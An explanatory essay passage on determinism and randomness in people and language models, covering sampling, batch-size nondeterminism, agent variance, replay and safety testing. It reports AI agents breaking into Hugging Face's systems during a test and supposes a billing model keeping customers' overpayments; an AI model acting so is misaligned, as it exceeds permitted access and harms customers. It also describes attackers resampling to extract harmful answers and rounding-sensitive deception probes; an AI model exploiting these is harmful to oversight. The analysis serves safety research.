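The flies made clusters of turns separated by long gaps. If a fly had turned at random with the same probability at every moment, the times between turns would have followed the same distribution as the times between clicks of a Geiger counter near radium. The researchers also tried to forecast each stretch of behaviour from the earlier record. Their forecasts improved when they gave extra weight to past moments that resembled the present one, which suggests that the rule behind the turning is nonlinear (a small change in the fly's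 state can have a disproportionately large effect).

The experiment is good evidence against the idea that a fly only reacts to its surroundings. The input i(t) in the rule s(t+1) = f(s(t), i(t)) stayed nearly constant while the behaviour varied, so the variation came mainly from inside the fly. But the fly's next state might follow from its present one, and Brembs says it is unknown whether the tiny disturbances that the fly's brain amplifies are truly random.

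### Models trained on people's choices

Large language models have made it possible to predict behaviour in many tasks without looking at the brain. Marcel Binz and colleagues (2025) built Centaur by training an existing model on the records of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices. They tested it on participants it had not seen, whose earlier choices in the same experiment it could use. For each choice, Centaur gives a probability to every option. The probability it gave to what people actually did averaged about 0.64, compared with about 0.57 for models that psychologists had designed for the particular tasks. (These are geometric means, which penalise confident mistakes heavily.)

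Critics doubt that Centaur works like a human mind. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could repeat back 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the questions in some tasks with an instruction to choose option A, and Centaur often still gave answers that suited the original questions. This suggests that it relies partly on patterns in the data that have little to do with understanding the task. That is a serious problem for scientists who want to use Centaur to explain thought, but it matters less here. Even if Centaur uses shortcuts to predict people's choices, its success shows that those choices are partly predictable, at least in experiments like the ones it was trained on.

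Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) tried to predict the responses of particular people. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, and the researchers gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered survey questions as that person. The model's answers matched the person's own 69 per cent of the time. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 81 per cent of the time. The model was therefore 85 per cent as accurate as the participants were at reproducing their own answers (69 divided by 81). It did less well at predicting how people behaved in economic games.

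The 85 per cent is the model's accuracy divided by people's own consistency, not the share of answers that the model got right. A model can score above 100 per cent on this measure. Suppose someone answers "yes" to a question nine times out of ten. Two of her answers will match with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 82 per cent. A model that always predicts "yes" for her will be right 90 per cent of the time, so it will score 90/82, or about 110 per cent. It would predict her answer better than her own earlier answer did, but it would not explain why she sometimes says "no".

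### Why accuracy does not settle determinism

Accurate prediction does not prove determinism. If a weighted coin comes up heads 95 per cent of the time purely by chance, anyone who always calls heads will be right equally often. Ruth could be just as predictable if her reasons for honesty are strong, even if her choices are not determined.

If a scanner could predict every press perfectly 7 seconds in advance, chance would have no influence on the choice in those last seconds, but it might have determined the brain activity that the scanner picked up. Determinism implies that the state of the world before Ruth's birth settled what she would do, and even a perfect prediction from her state this morning would not show that.

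Failed predictions don't disprove determinism either. A brain scanner measures the combined activity of many thousands of cells, so it misses most of what might determine a choice. And if the brain is chaotic, even a tiny error in measuring its state could make a prediction wrong.

Better measurements can still reveal hidden causes of human choices, but they can't show that there are none left to find. If accuracy rose from 60 to 95 per cent when researchers recorded more neurons, most of what had looked like noise would turn out to have had hidden causes. If accuracy stopped rising at 80 per cent, the remaining errors might come from chance or from something nobody had recorded.

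Physicists have ruled out some hidden causes without measuring them. Experiments on pairs of entangled particles have found correlations that hidden properties carried by each particle could not produce without some influence from a distance. These results still allow deterministic theories such as Bohm's, in which distant particles affect each other. Nobody knows of anything in human decisions that would make a similar test possible.

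### Why nobody can run a person twice

The most direct test of determinism would be to put a system into exactly the same state many times, with the same inputs, and see whether it always does the same thing. If it didn't, the details the experimenters had restored would not be enough to determine what it did. Engineers can come close to this with many computer programs, but no one can do it with a person.

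After Ruth has decided about the refund once, she remembers doing so, and the connections between her nerve cells are slightly different, so a second run would start from a different state. Memory loss removes only part of this problem. People with transient global amnesia, who cannot form new memories for some hours, often repeat the same few questions in almost the same words. This suggests how much behaviour can repeat when a person's state and surroundings stay similar. But their hormones, their breathing and the position of every molecule still change, so a difference between two repetitions would not be evidence of chance.

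Researchers would also have to fully record and then restore Ruth's brain. No existing method can do either for a living human brain, and if quantum details affect what she does, the no-cloning theorem rules out copying its unknown state exactly. They could restore a coarser state, such as the firing rate of every nerve cell. If Ruth then refunded the money in some runs and kept it in others, they would know that firing rates don't determine the choice, but the difference might come from ion channels or water molecules whose positions they hadn't restored.

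## How far AI systems are deterministic

Engineers can rerun a language model from an earlier state, which nobody can do with a person. But a chatbot often gives different answers when asked the same question several times. Much of this variation comes from a random draw that programmers include on purpose. The rest comes from the way servers do arithmetic, and it remains even with the random draw turned off.

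### One token at a time

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain what happens each time a model writes a token:

1. A program assembles the context, which includes the instructions, the conversation so far and any part of the reply that the model has already written.
2. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them.
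3. A formula converts the scores into probabilities.
4. The sampler chooses a token and adds it to the context, and the process starts again.

In the third step, a token with score z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. Suppose the billing model has only two possible tokens, "refund" with a score of 2 and "keep" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the probability of "refund" is

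e² / (e² + e¹) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73.

Dividing by a temperature of 0.5 turns the scores into 4 and 2 and raises the probability of the higher-scoring token to 0.88. A temperature of 0 would mean dividing by zero, so programs skip the formula and take the token with the highest score.

As before, the sampler writes "refund" if its random number is below the probability of "refund". Suppose the number is 0.80:

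| Temperature | Probability of "refund" | Probability of "keep" | Token chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | "keep" |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.12 | "refund" |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | "refund", whatever the number |

The scores and the random number are the same in every row, so the temperature alone changes the answer.

### What a seed fixes

Hydari and Iqbal describe the model's output in two ways. In simplified notation, the first is

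Y ~ D(P(· | S)).

Here S is the context, P(· | S) gives the probabilities that the model computes from it, and D is the procedure for choosing tokens. The sign ~ means that the output Y is a random draw. The second description adds R, the current state of the pseudo-random number generator:

Y = D(P(· | S), R).

Now Y is a function of its inputs. The first description is a stochastic rule and the second a deterministic one, but both describe the same machine. The first just leaves out R, much as the description of the worn wheel left out its chipped tooth. (If a physical device such as a photon detector supplied the numbers, there would be no R to add.)

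Fixing R is enough because two copies of a model with the same context and generator state compute the same probabilities and get the same random number, so they choose the same token. Their contexts and generator states then still match, so they also choose the same next token and every one after that. Hydari and Iqbal supply a short program for trying this with two copies of GPT-2, a small early language model, at a temperature of 0.8.

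The argument assumes that the same context always leads to the same probabilities. The model calculates these probabilities from the context using only a long series of multiplications, additions and similar operations. Engineers sometimes add randomness during training, for example by switching off random parts of the network, but they normally remove it before anyone uses the model. Models that "reason" before answering work the same way. Their reasoning consists of more tokens, and the network makes no hidden random choice among lines of thought.

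Users often can't hold R constant. According to Hydari and Iqbal, some commercial services let customers set a seed but promise only to do their best to repeat an answer, because the underlying equipment may change. A shared server also has to keep each customer's random numbers separate. If ten requests shared one generator, the numbers each one got would depend on the other nine. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by giving each request its own generator state.

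### Why answers still vary at temperature 0

At temperature 0, a language model makes no random draw, so the same question should always get the same answer. In practice it often doesn't, because computers round numbers during the calculation and the rounding can differ between runs.

Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4, 4 and 4. If it adds them from left to right, 1,000 + 4 is 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. The same happens with the other two fours, so the total is 1,000. If it adds them in pairs, the first pair again gives 1,000, but the second gives 8, and it rounds the total of 1,008 to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but the order of additions can still change the last digits of the total.

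The order in which a server adds numbers depends on how busy it is. To save time, it processes many people's requests together in a batch, and its programs divide up the work according to the size of the batch. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a chip with only one sum to do splits it between two processors, which amounts to adding in pairs. When it has four sums, each processor takes whole sums and adds the numbers in each from left to right. The same request can therefore get slightly different scores depending on how many other people are using the service. If the top two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one scores higher.

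Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote in 2025, argues that a language model can give different outputs for the same prompt because the batch size, the number of requests processed together, keeps changing. Many engineers had blamed parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order. But programs that run language models typically avoid operations whose result depends on which processor finishes first, and they do the same thing each time they get a batch of the same size. When He multiplied the same two large tables of numbers a thousand times on one chip, every result was identical to the last digit.

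To test this, Horace He asked the model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, with answers of 1,000 tokens each. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The 992 must have diverged from one another later. With programs that add in the same order whatever the size of the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical.

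This is strong evidence for the explanation, because He changed only the arithmetic programs and all the variation disappeared. The fix slowed the server down. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the usual software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one.

### Near-ties

At most steps, the top two scores are far enough apart that small errors don't matter, as with the states of Turing's digital machines. If "refund" scores 2 and "keep" scores 1, a model at temperature 0 will still pick "refund" despite a rounding error in the fourth decimal place.

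In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much rounding changes token probabilities. They ran each prompt 50 times alongside other prompts, using several models and four kinds of chip. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably from run to run, while those close to 0 or 1 hardly moved. The formula for the probabilities explains this pattern, which was similar for every model and chip. With two tokens at temperature 1, a small change δ in the gap between their scores changes a probability p by about p(1 − p)δ. If δ is 0.1, a probability of 0.5 changes by about 0.025, but one of 0.99 changes by only about 0.001.

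So rounding can also change the output when the sampler is on and the seed is fixed. In the example above, the exact probability of "refund" was 0.7311, so a random number of 0.7300 gives "refund". If rounding narrows the gap between the scores by 0.01, the probability falls to 0.7291, and the same number gives "keep".

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared a small model's scores for a text processed alone with its scores for the same text in a batch of 32. The highest-scoring token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions, or 0.19 per cent. At all 62, the top two scores had been less than 0.05 apart. When they processed the text alone twice, nothing changed.

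Even such a low rate affects many long answers. If each token had a 0.19 per cent chance of changing, independently of the others, the chance of at least one change in 500 tokens would be 1 − 0.9981⁵⁰⁰, or about 61 per cent. After the first change, the model is continuing a different text. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. The two answers to a request often matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first different token they rarely matched for long again. The two billiard shots in the first section separated similarly after hitting the rounded obstacle.

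The studies disagree about how batch size affects variation. Fu and colleagues found more variation in larger batches, up to 16 requests. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found almost no difference between batches of 2 and 64, and exactly the same results for 16, 32 and 64. They used texts of a single length, which may have given the chip fewer ways to divide the work. They found that the variation disappeared at certain text lengths, so an engineer who tested only those lengths would wrongly conclude that the server always gives the same output for the same input.

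### What it costs to get the same answer

Companies could make their servers' output reproducible, but most methods slow the servers down. Zhao and colleagues report that programs which always add numbers in the same order can reduce a server's token output by up to 74 per cent. Gond and colleagues got 931 tokens a second from a server that was handling eleven requests with the standard software. When one of the eleven needed a reproducible answer, the whole batch had to use the slower programs, and the rate fell to 415.

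Their own system, LLM-42, generates tokens the fast way and then checks them. The checking step always processes the same number of tokens, so it always adds numbers in the same order. If it produces a different token, the system discards the original token and everything after it, then continues from the corrected one. When one request in eleven had to be reproducible, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens a second, and more than half of the requests in their tests never needed a correction. CoRun instead processes each prompt separately, then adds dummy requests to keep every batch the same size. This was between 15 and 324 per cent faster than adding numbers in a fixed order.

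CoRun guarantees the same answer to a request regardless of which other requests the server is handling or when they arrive. The guarantee holds only if the model, seed, settings, hardware, software and division of work among chips stay the same. Someone who reruns a request after the company has replaced its chips may get a different answer.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried changing the model instead. They trained a small model on school mathematics problems and penalised it whenever its top two scores were too close. Compared with ordinary training on the same problems, this reduced the number of changed tokens from 197 to 128. The share of answers that differed between a batch of 32 and a single request fell from 53.8 to 38.1 per cent, but the share of problems the model got right also fell, from 35.9 to 33.1 per cent. The remaining changes occurred where the gap between the top two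 scores was about as wide as before, because the training makes near-ties rarer but does not affect rounding. They had more success with a more precise number format, which eliminated the changes in a test of 32,640 positions but needs about twice as much memory and computation.

### It depends on what counts as input

Whether the server in He's experiment is deterministic depends on what one counts as its input. Write x for one user's request and c for everything else that affects the arithmetic, such as the other requests in the batch. At temperature 0, the answer is

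y = F(x, c).

The server is deterministic given both x and c, since F gives one answer for each combination. A user controls only x. For her, the probability of an answer is the total probability of all the circumstances c that would produce it:

P(y | x) = the sum of P(c) over every c for which F(x, c) = y.

In the Feynman experiment, a user would have seen "New York City" in 0.8 per cent of the answers, as if a sampler had chosen those words with that probability. But there was no sampler, and all the variation came from c. Thinking Machines likewise calls the server deterministic but its results nondeterministic from each user's point of view.

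The server's history also belongs in c, though it is easy to leave out. A server often saves its work on the beginning of a text and reuses it when a later request begins the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) describes tests in which requests went to a server one at a time, so that no other request could affect the batch. Reusing saved work could still change the answer, because the server then processed fewer of the request's tokens at once and so added numbers in a different order.

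Couto's claim that AI systems are "deterministic by construction" is true of F, unless a physical source of randomness is built in, but false if it means that a user will get the same answer twice. People who say that a chatbot can't be deterministic because its answers vary make the opposite mistake, since F is a fixed function and only c varies.

Whether the state of the world last week determined today's answer depends partly on other people, because c depends on when they send their messages. If quantum chance in somebody's brain can delay a keystroke, it can in principle change the batch, and so the answer that a stranger gets. Settling whether the answer was determined in Laplace's sense is therefore no easier than settling whether human actions are.

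The same distinction applies to people. They are not deterministic if the input is just the question, as the changed answers in Hey and Orme's experiment show, but they may be if the input is their complete state.

| What stays the same | Language model | Person |
|---|---|---|
| The question | Answers often vary | Answers often vary |
| The question and the conditions that a user or experimenter can easily control | Answers may vary, even at temperature 0 | Answers may vary |
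| Everything that affects the answer | The same answer each time, in the tests described above | Nobody can run the test |

It is unfair to compare a person and a machine using the top row for the person and the bottom row for the machine. The model could have answered the same letter differently if the server had been busier, so somebody who says that Ruth could have answered it differently but the model could not is probably making this unfair comparison.

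The two cases do differ, though. Engineers can find out what belongs in c, hold it constant and check that the answer stops varying. A model's parameters also normally stay the same between requests, so a new conversation restores much of its earlier state, while Ruth would remember the first letter. Finally, c has little to do with the subject of the question, since the number of other people using a server is no reason to give a refund. Much of what varies in Ruth from day to day, such as what she remembers about a customer, may be a reason to give one.

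### How agents turn one token into a different action

Engineers call a program an "agent" if it lets a language model take actions as well as write text, whether or not it meets a philosophical definition of agency. Hydari and Iqbal describe an agent as a loop in which the model writes text, the program interprets that text as an action, a tool such as a customer database returns a result, and the result is added to the context for the next round.

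In one example, a customer-support agent can look up an order (probability 0.637), pass the case to a person (0.202), ask a question (0.142) or refuse the request (0.019). These probabilities are made up. The chance that two independent runs start with the same action is the sum of the squares, about 0.47, so they start differently more than half the time. One run might find a double payment and refund it, while the other leaves the case waiting for a member of staff.

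Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much AI agents' results vary when they repeat the same tasks. They gave 500 programming tasks to agents built on three models and ran every set-up ten times, collecting 60,000 runs. The share of tasks an agent solved varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its worst and best runs. Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce this spread. Runs usually diverged within the first few per cent of their tokens and then took different approaches to the problem.

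An agent's average score doesn't show much of this variation. One agent solved an average of 34.4 per cent of the tasks per attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9 per cent of them at least once but only 15.5 per cent every time. The variation was much smaller for MemCode, a system that gives agents a long-term memory. *MemCode* (2026) reports scores between 77.9 and 78.7 per cent on questions about long conversations across six runs at temperature 0.

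Randomness sometimes improves a model's results. With the same supporting software, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4 per cent of the programming tasks at a temperature of 1 and only 20.4 per cent at 0. This fits Turing's suggestion that a random element is useful in a search, but not every model benefits. Devstral-2 did equally well at 0.2 and at 0.

Models also differ in how soon their runs diverge. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), agents had to search for information, and the first search largely determined what they did afterwards. Agents built on Llama had diverged by the second step in about half of the tasks, compared with 4 to 6 per cent for those built on Claude and GPT-5.

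*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) examined 1,140 runs by agents built on six models and found that they reliably used the same tools in the same order, but varied the details of what they asked the tools to do. Only differences in the order of tools were linked to failure. The same agent can be nearly deterministic when described only by which tools it uses, and much less so when described word by word, which illustrates List's point about levels.

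But details can matter a great deal in some jobs. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) describes agents that handled the same patient's case repeatedly and placed medical orders. At a higher temperature, the rate at which two runs disagreed rose from 8 to 29 per cent for one model and from 33 to 78 per cent for another. In one of the four set-ups, the clinical content of the orders differed.

Runs sometimes differ because their inputs differ. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) describes groups of language models that talk to one another. Separate runs led to different conversations even at temperature 0, partly because each run gave the models new names. The names appeared in the conversation, and the models' replies could preserve or amplify the difference. A fully deterministic system would also produce different conversations if somebody changed the names.

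### Which parts of a run engineers can repeat

Hydari and Iqbal list six layers at which an agent's behaviour can vary. Here they are with examples from the billing model:

| Layer | Example | Can engineers repeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing tokens | The sampler draws "keep" | Often, with the same model, context, settings and generator state |
| Computing the scores | A busier server changes the scores slightly | Sometimes on their own servers, but usually not on somebody else's |
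| Assembling the context | The program retrieves an older refund policy | Yes, if they saved the full context |
| Interpreting the output | A delay makes the program try again | Sometimes, if the software and the timing are the same |
| Tools and surroundings | The payment record has changed since yesterday | Only with saved copies, simulated tools or recorded results |
| Consequences for the organisation | The customer doesn't get his money back | Not directly, though they can trace how it happened |

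A seed controls only the first layer, so a web page can still change and a database can still time out. Setting the temperature to 0 removes the random draw in that layer but doesn't affect the other five. To find out why the agent kept somebody's money, an engineer therefore needs a record of everything the model received and did, as well as its final reply.

Such a record contains only the replies to requests the agent made in the original run. If the agent looked up the customer's payments then but looks up his address during the replay, the record has no reply to play back. A saved copy of the database solves this problem because it can answer new requests. The engineer can also play back the customer's letters, but can't save a copy of the customer, so if the agent asks him something new, nobody knows what he would have said.

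## Whether determinism makes an AI system safer

Knowing whether an AI system is deterministic is not enough to tell whether it is safe. A landmine that explodes every time somebody steps on it is reliable but dangerous, and a machine that draws lottery numbers at random hurts nobody. Some people argue that an AI system is safe because it is deterministic and only follows its program, or unsafe because it is not deterministic and so nobody can rely on it. More sensible versions of these arguments are that determinism might make faults easier to find and repair, and that randomness might make safety tests less trustworthy.

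### What exact replay provides

Suppose the billing model keeps a customer's money and the company wants to know why. If the model is deterministic and the engineers saved everything that affected its answer, they can run the letter again and get the same mistake as often as they like. They can then change one thing at a time. If the model writes "refund" once they delete a sentence about the company's finances, that sentence made the difference. (Verschure's proposed tests of agency rely on interventions like this.)

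With a sampled model, one run with the sentence and one without it would show very little. If deleting the sentence raised the probability of a refund from 0.6 to 0.7, the engineers would need about 350 runs of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change with the usual statistical test.

Replay also helps with regression tests, in which engineers rerun old cases after every change to a program to see whether they have broken anything. If the program's answers vary between runs anyway, a different answer may have nothing to do with the change. An outside auditor can also rerun a decision to check the company's account of it. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that this is essential for decisions such as how to allocate capital. It argues that the answer must be correct and stay the same tomorrow, and that an independent party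 must be able to reconstruct it from the same inputs. The paper concludes that language models are the wrong basis for such decisions, even with logs and human reviewers.

That is a reasonable demand for a bank, but a repeatable answer can still be wrong. The paper itself points out that the reasoning a model writes down may not reflect what produced its answer. An exact replay would reproduce any misleading explanation along with the mistake.

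Replaying a decision can also fail on different chips, because they can round numbers differently. *Deterministic Narrative Gravity* (2026) describes a historical simulation in which a language model's results repeated exactly as long as the developers kept the hardware and software fixed, but not always when the hardware changed. An auditor using different chips might therefore fail to reproduce a decision that the company had reported honestly.

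Engineers can also replay a sampled model, even the quantum model, if they recorded its random numbers. An investigator therefore needs reproducibility rather than determinism, which only reduces how much the company has to record.

### Why knowing the program is not enough

Any deterministic program "only follows its program", including one written to steal money. The phrase is reassuring only if people know what the program will do. People can often work out what a short program will do by reading it, but a language model's behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, which nobody can read as instructions.

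No program can examine every other program and report correctly whether it would ever do something harmful, though such a checker would help. The reason comes from the halting problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Running the program does not settle this, because a program still running after a year might stop the next day. Turing's 1937 result about machines that may or may not reply "Yes" is closely related.

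Suppose somebody had written a program H that always gave the right answer. An opponent could then use it to build another program, D, which works as follows:

1. D takes the text of any program as its input.
2. D runs H to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input.
3. If H's answer is "it stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H's answer is "it runs forever", D stops.

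When D is given its own text, it runs forever if H's answer is that D stops, and it stops if H's answer is that D runs forever. H is wrong in both cases, so no program can do what H was supposed to do. The argument involves no chance, and every step D takes is determined.

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to nearly everything people might want to know about a program's behaviour. Rice's theorem covers any property of the outputs a program gives for its inputs, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. No general procedure can always tell which programs have it.

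For example, suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever output the command "delete all records". To find out whether a program P stops, somebody could write a new program that runs P, ignores its output, and then outputs "delete all records". The new program outputs the command only if P stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

These theorems rule out any single method that works for every program, but engineers can still prove that a particular program is safe, especially if they wrote it with a proof in mind. The theorems also assume unlimited memory. A real computer has a limited number of states, so if it runs for more steps than it has states, it must have repeated one, and a deterministic machine that repeats a state will loop forever. Somebody could therefore settle the question in principle by waiting, but a machine with only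 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, which is far too many to wait through.

A language model that stops after a fixed number of tokens poses no halting problem, and in principle engineers could test it on every possible letter. But Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ sequences of just 20 tokens, so engineers have to test a sample of inputs and hope that the rest are similar. Determinism guarantees that the model will treat a tested letter the same way next time, but not that it will treat an untested one well.

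### Two systems that fail equally often

Suppose two systems answer customers' letters. System A fails at random in 1 run out of 10,000, whatever the letter. System B always fails on 1 letter in 10,000 and never on the others. Testers and customers both draw letters independently from the same huge collection.

The chance that either system passes 1,000 tests without a failure is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent. In a million uses, each will fail about 100 times. Nobody could tell them apart from these figures, but they differ in other ways:

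| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Passes 1,000 tests on separate letters | About 90% of the time | About 90% of the time |
| Failures in a million uses | About 100 | About 100 |
| Testers run one letter 30,000 times | 95% chance of seeing a failure | The first run shows everything |
| Somebody reruns a letter that failed | Almost always succeeds | Always fails |
| Two copies both fail on the same new letter | 1 time in 100 million | 1 time in 10,000 |
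| An attacker sends a letter that once failed | Fails 1 time in 10,000 | Fails every time |

A tester who repeats a single letter will eventually find A's fault but may never find B's, which appears only on letters the tester hasn't tried. But B's fault is much easier to study once found. Engineers can reproduce it, repair it and add the letter to their regression tests, though this doesn't tell them which other letters fail. After repairing A, they would need about 30,000 runs without a failure to be reasonably confident that it failed less often than before.

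B is worse against an attacker. Finding a first failure takes about 10,000 attempts with either system. After that, B's attacker can cause a failure at will and tell other people how to do it, while A's attacker has to start again each time, and the company may notice. A second copy is a good safeguard for A but useless for B, because both copies of B will fail on the same letter. Software is easy to copy, so the company might run a thousand copies of B, and that letter would defeat all of them.

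The two totals of about 100 also depend on customers' letters being independent. If a popular website publishes a complaint template that B happens to fail on, B may fail thousands of times in a day, while A's failures would stay close to 100 in a million. A customer whose letter A mishandles can send it again, but B would give her the same wrong answer until she changed the wording.

If A's randomness comes from a pseudo-random number generator, A is a deterministic system that fails on 1 in 10,000 combinations of a letter and a generator state. It still differs from B because its failures depend on something that changes when a person sends the same letter again. If A failed only once in a trillion runs, its randomness would be no reason to prefer B.

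### Refusals that depend on the seed

Real language models fall between these two systems, because their chance of failing varies from one input to another. Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and testers often check this by making each request once. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how much the result of such a test depends on chance. Larsen gave 876 harmful requests to four fairly small models (7 to 12 billion parameters), running each request 20 times per model, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. Another language model labelled each of the 70,080 replies as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. For 18 to 28 per cent of the requests, depending on the model, the 20 replies did not all receive the same label.

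Many of these changes were only between refusing and answering partially. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average share of requests with a change fell from 24.9 to 11.4 per cent. The replies also varied more on some subjects than others. A request was classed as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies had the same label. By that measure, 89 per cent of requests for copyrighted text were unstable, but none of the 15 requests about self-harm were. The replies seem to vary mostly where it is unclear whether an answer would do harm.

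At a temperature of 1, the AI judge gave an average of 19.4 per cent of requests different labels when the seed changed. At a temperature of 0, where the seed should make no difference, the average was 7.8 per cent. Rounding on the server probably explains much of the variation at 0, but the judge also contributed. One model gave five identical replies to each of 154 requests, and the judge labelled 9 of those sets inconsistently. A safety test that uses an AI judge can therefore give different results even when the system's replies are identical.

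These results support the more sensible version of the second claim. For one model, a single reply matched the majority of five replies 98.7 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0, but only 90.3 per cent at 1. Testers can deal with this by asking more than once, but an attacker can also ask repeatedly. The 20 runs included at least one full answer for 454 combinations of a request and a model, about 13 per cent of the total. For 69 per cent of those, an attacker would need five attempts or fewer on average to get a full answer.

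But a stable model isn't necessarily safe, since one that helped with every harmful request would never change its answer. Among the four models, Gemma 3 changed its answers least often but also refused least often (78.5 per cent of the time), while Qwen 3 refused 92.5 per cent of the time and was less stable. Full answers to harmful requests were rarest at a temperature of 1, at 3 per cent, though Larsen suspects this was because the models were less coherent. The experiment didn't include larger models, which may behave differently.

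### The case against deterministic testing

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, argue that determinism can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose each reply to a certain request has a probability q of being harmful. Somebody who draws k replies will get at least one harmful reply with probability

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

If q is 0.01 and k is 16, this is about 15 per cent. A tester who sets the temperature to 0 sees only one reply. If that reply is safe, the tester records no risk, however many times users later regenerate the answer. Joshi and colleagues call this concealed risk. They add that a request an attacker finds to defeat a deterministic model will work reliably, as it does with system B.

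The formula is correct, but the problem it describes arises from testing a model one way and using it another. If the company also runs the model at a temperature of 0 when customers use it, and controls the rounding, the other replies never appear and the test gives the right result for that request. The danger then comes from requests nobody has tested, such as the same request in different words. Joshi and colleagues recommend testing paraphrases too, which is good advice for any model.

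They also claim that the gap between the two kinds of test is large and grows as models become more capable. The evidence for this is weak. They list failure rates for several well-known models, but describe the values as simulated in the captions. In Larsen's measurements, the models gave more full answers to harmful requests at temperature 0 than at 1, which doesn't fit the idea that temperature 0 always makes a model look safer. The measurements do confirm that repeated requests can bring out answers that a single test misses.

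A language model that samples with a pseudo-random generator fits both a deterministic and a stochastic description, although Joshi and colleagues call it "a category error" to treat language models as deterministic programs.

Thinking Machines takes nearly the opposite position and treats variation at a temperature of 0 as a fault to repair. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* goes further and rejects language models for important calculations, partly because their output varies. The practical disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Joshi and colleagues accept that engineers need exact repetition for regression tests, investigations and some kinds of training. For most other purposes, they want the frequencies of different answers to be stable, or at least the meaning of the answers. A company could, for instance, require its model to refund double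 payments in 99.9 per cent of cases every month without requiring any two letters to have the same wording. It would then test the model many times under the settings its customers get, and use a deterministic mode to investigate failures.

### Monitors that read a model's internal activity

Some companies also monitor their models with *probes*, small programs that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception or misuse. Engineers usually train a probe under one set of conditions and then use it on a server where the batch size and number format may differ. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, tested 768 probes on three models to see whether the resulting rounding errors change a probe's output.

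When the probes were applied to a model's activity at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything, only 0.076 per cent of their verdicts changed. By the 20th token of the reply, the figure was 2.8 per cent. Most of the increase came from changes in the text. Where rounding had produced different tokens in two runs, 12.9 per cent of the verdicts differed, compared with 0.15 per cent where the tokens were the same. With the most precise number format, changing the batch size did not alter any of the tokens or any of the 201,960 verdicts.

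A company that looked only at average accuracy would miss most of this. At the 20th token, accuracy changed by just 0.31 percentage points, because new mistakes and new correct verdicts nearly cancelled out. But an investigator who reruns a request to find out why an alarm went off may find that it doesn't go off again. The investigator can largely avoid this problem by saving the text that the model originally wrote and running the probe on that.

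The probes in this experiment classified film reviews and spam messages, not dangerous behaviour. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive to rounding, because they have harder distinctions to make.

### Reliable pursuit of a bad goal

Better tests and probes can help people find out what a system does, but making the system deterministic does not improve its goals. Suppose the billing model has a goal of protecting revenue, and so keeps overpayments in 3 cases out of 10. Sampling is the only reason the other 7 customers get their money back. At a temperature of 0, the model might refund everyone, or it might keep everyone's money, which would be more predictable but much worse.

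To judge how dangerous the AI model is, the company needs to know what goals it pursues, how capable it is, which accounts it can reach and whether people can stop it. The quarantine model that some free-will sceptics defend likewise depends on what someone is likely to do, not on whether their choices are determined.

OpenAI reported that in July 2026 a large group of its AI agents, while taking a cybersecurity test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together, and what they seemed to be trying to achieve. The answers would matter just as much if every token the agents wrote had been determined in advance.

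### The legal definition of AI

The European Union's AI Act applies only to systems that meet the definition in its Article 3(1), as the European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain. The definition, which SCL's *European Commission publishes draft guidelines on AI system definition* quotes in full, describes an AI system as a machine-based system that has some level of autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, content or decisions. The system may also adapt after people start using it, but it doesn't have to.

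The Act's definition of an AI system does not mention determinism or randomness. AOC's *La Comissió Europea publica unes directrius sobre la definició de sistemes d'IA* explains "autonomy" in the definition as some degree of independence of action, a much weaker requirement than the freedom philosophers argue about. Recital 12, part of the Act's introductory text, treats the ability to infer as a key characteristic of AI. It excludes systems that only carry out rules people wrote in full, but includes programs that reason from knowledge people have encoded, many of which are entirely deterministic.

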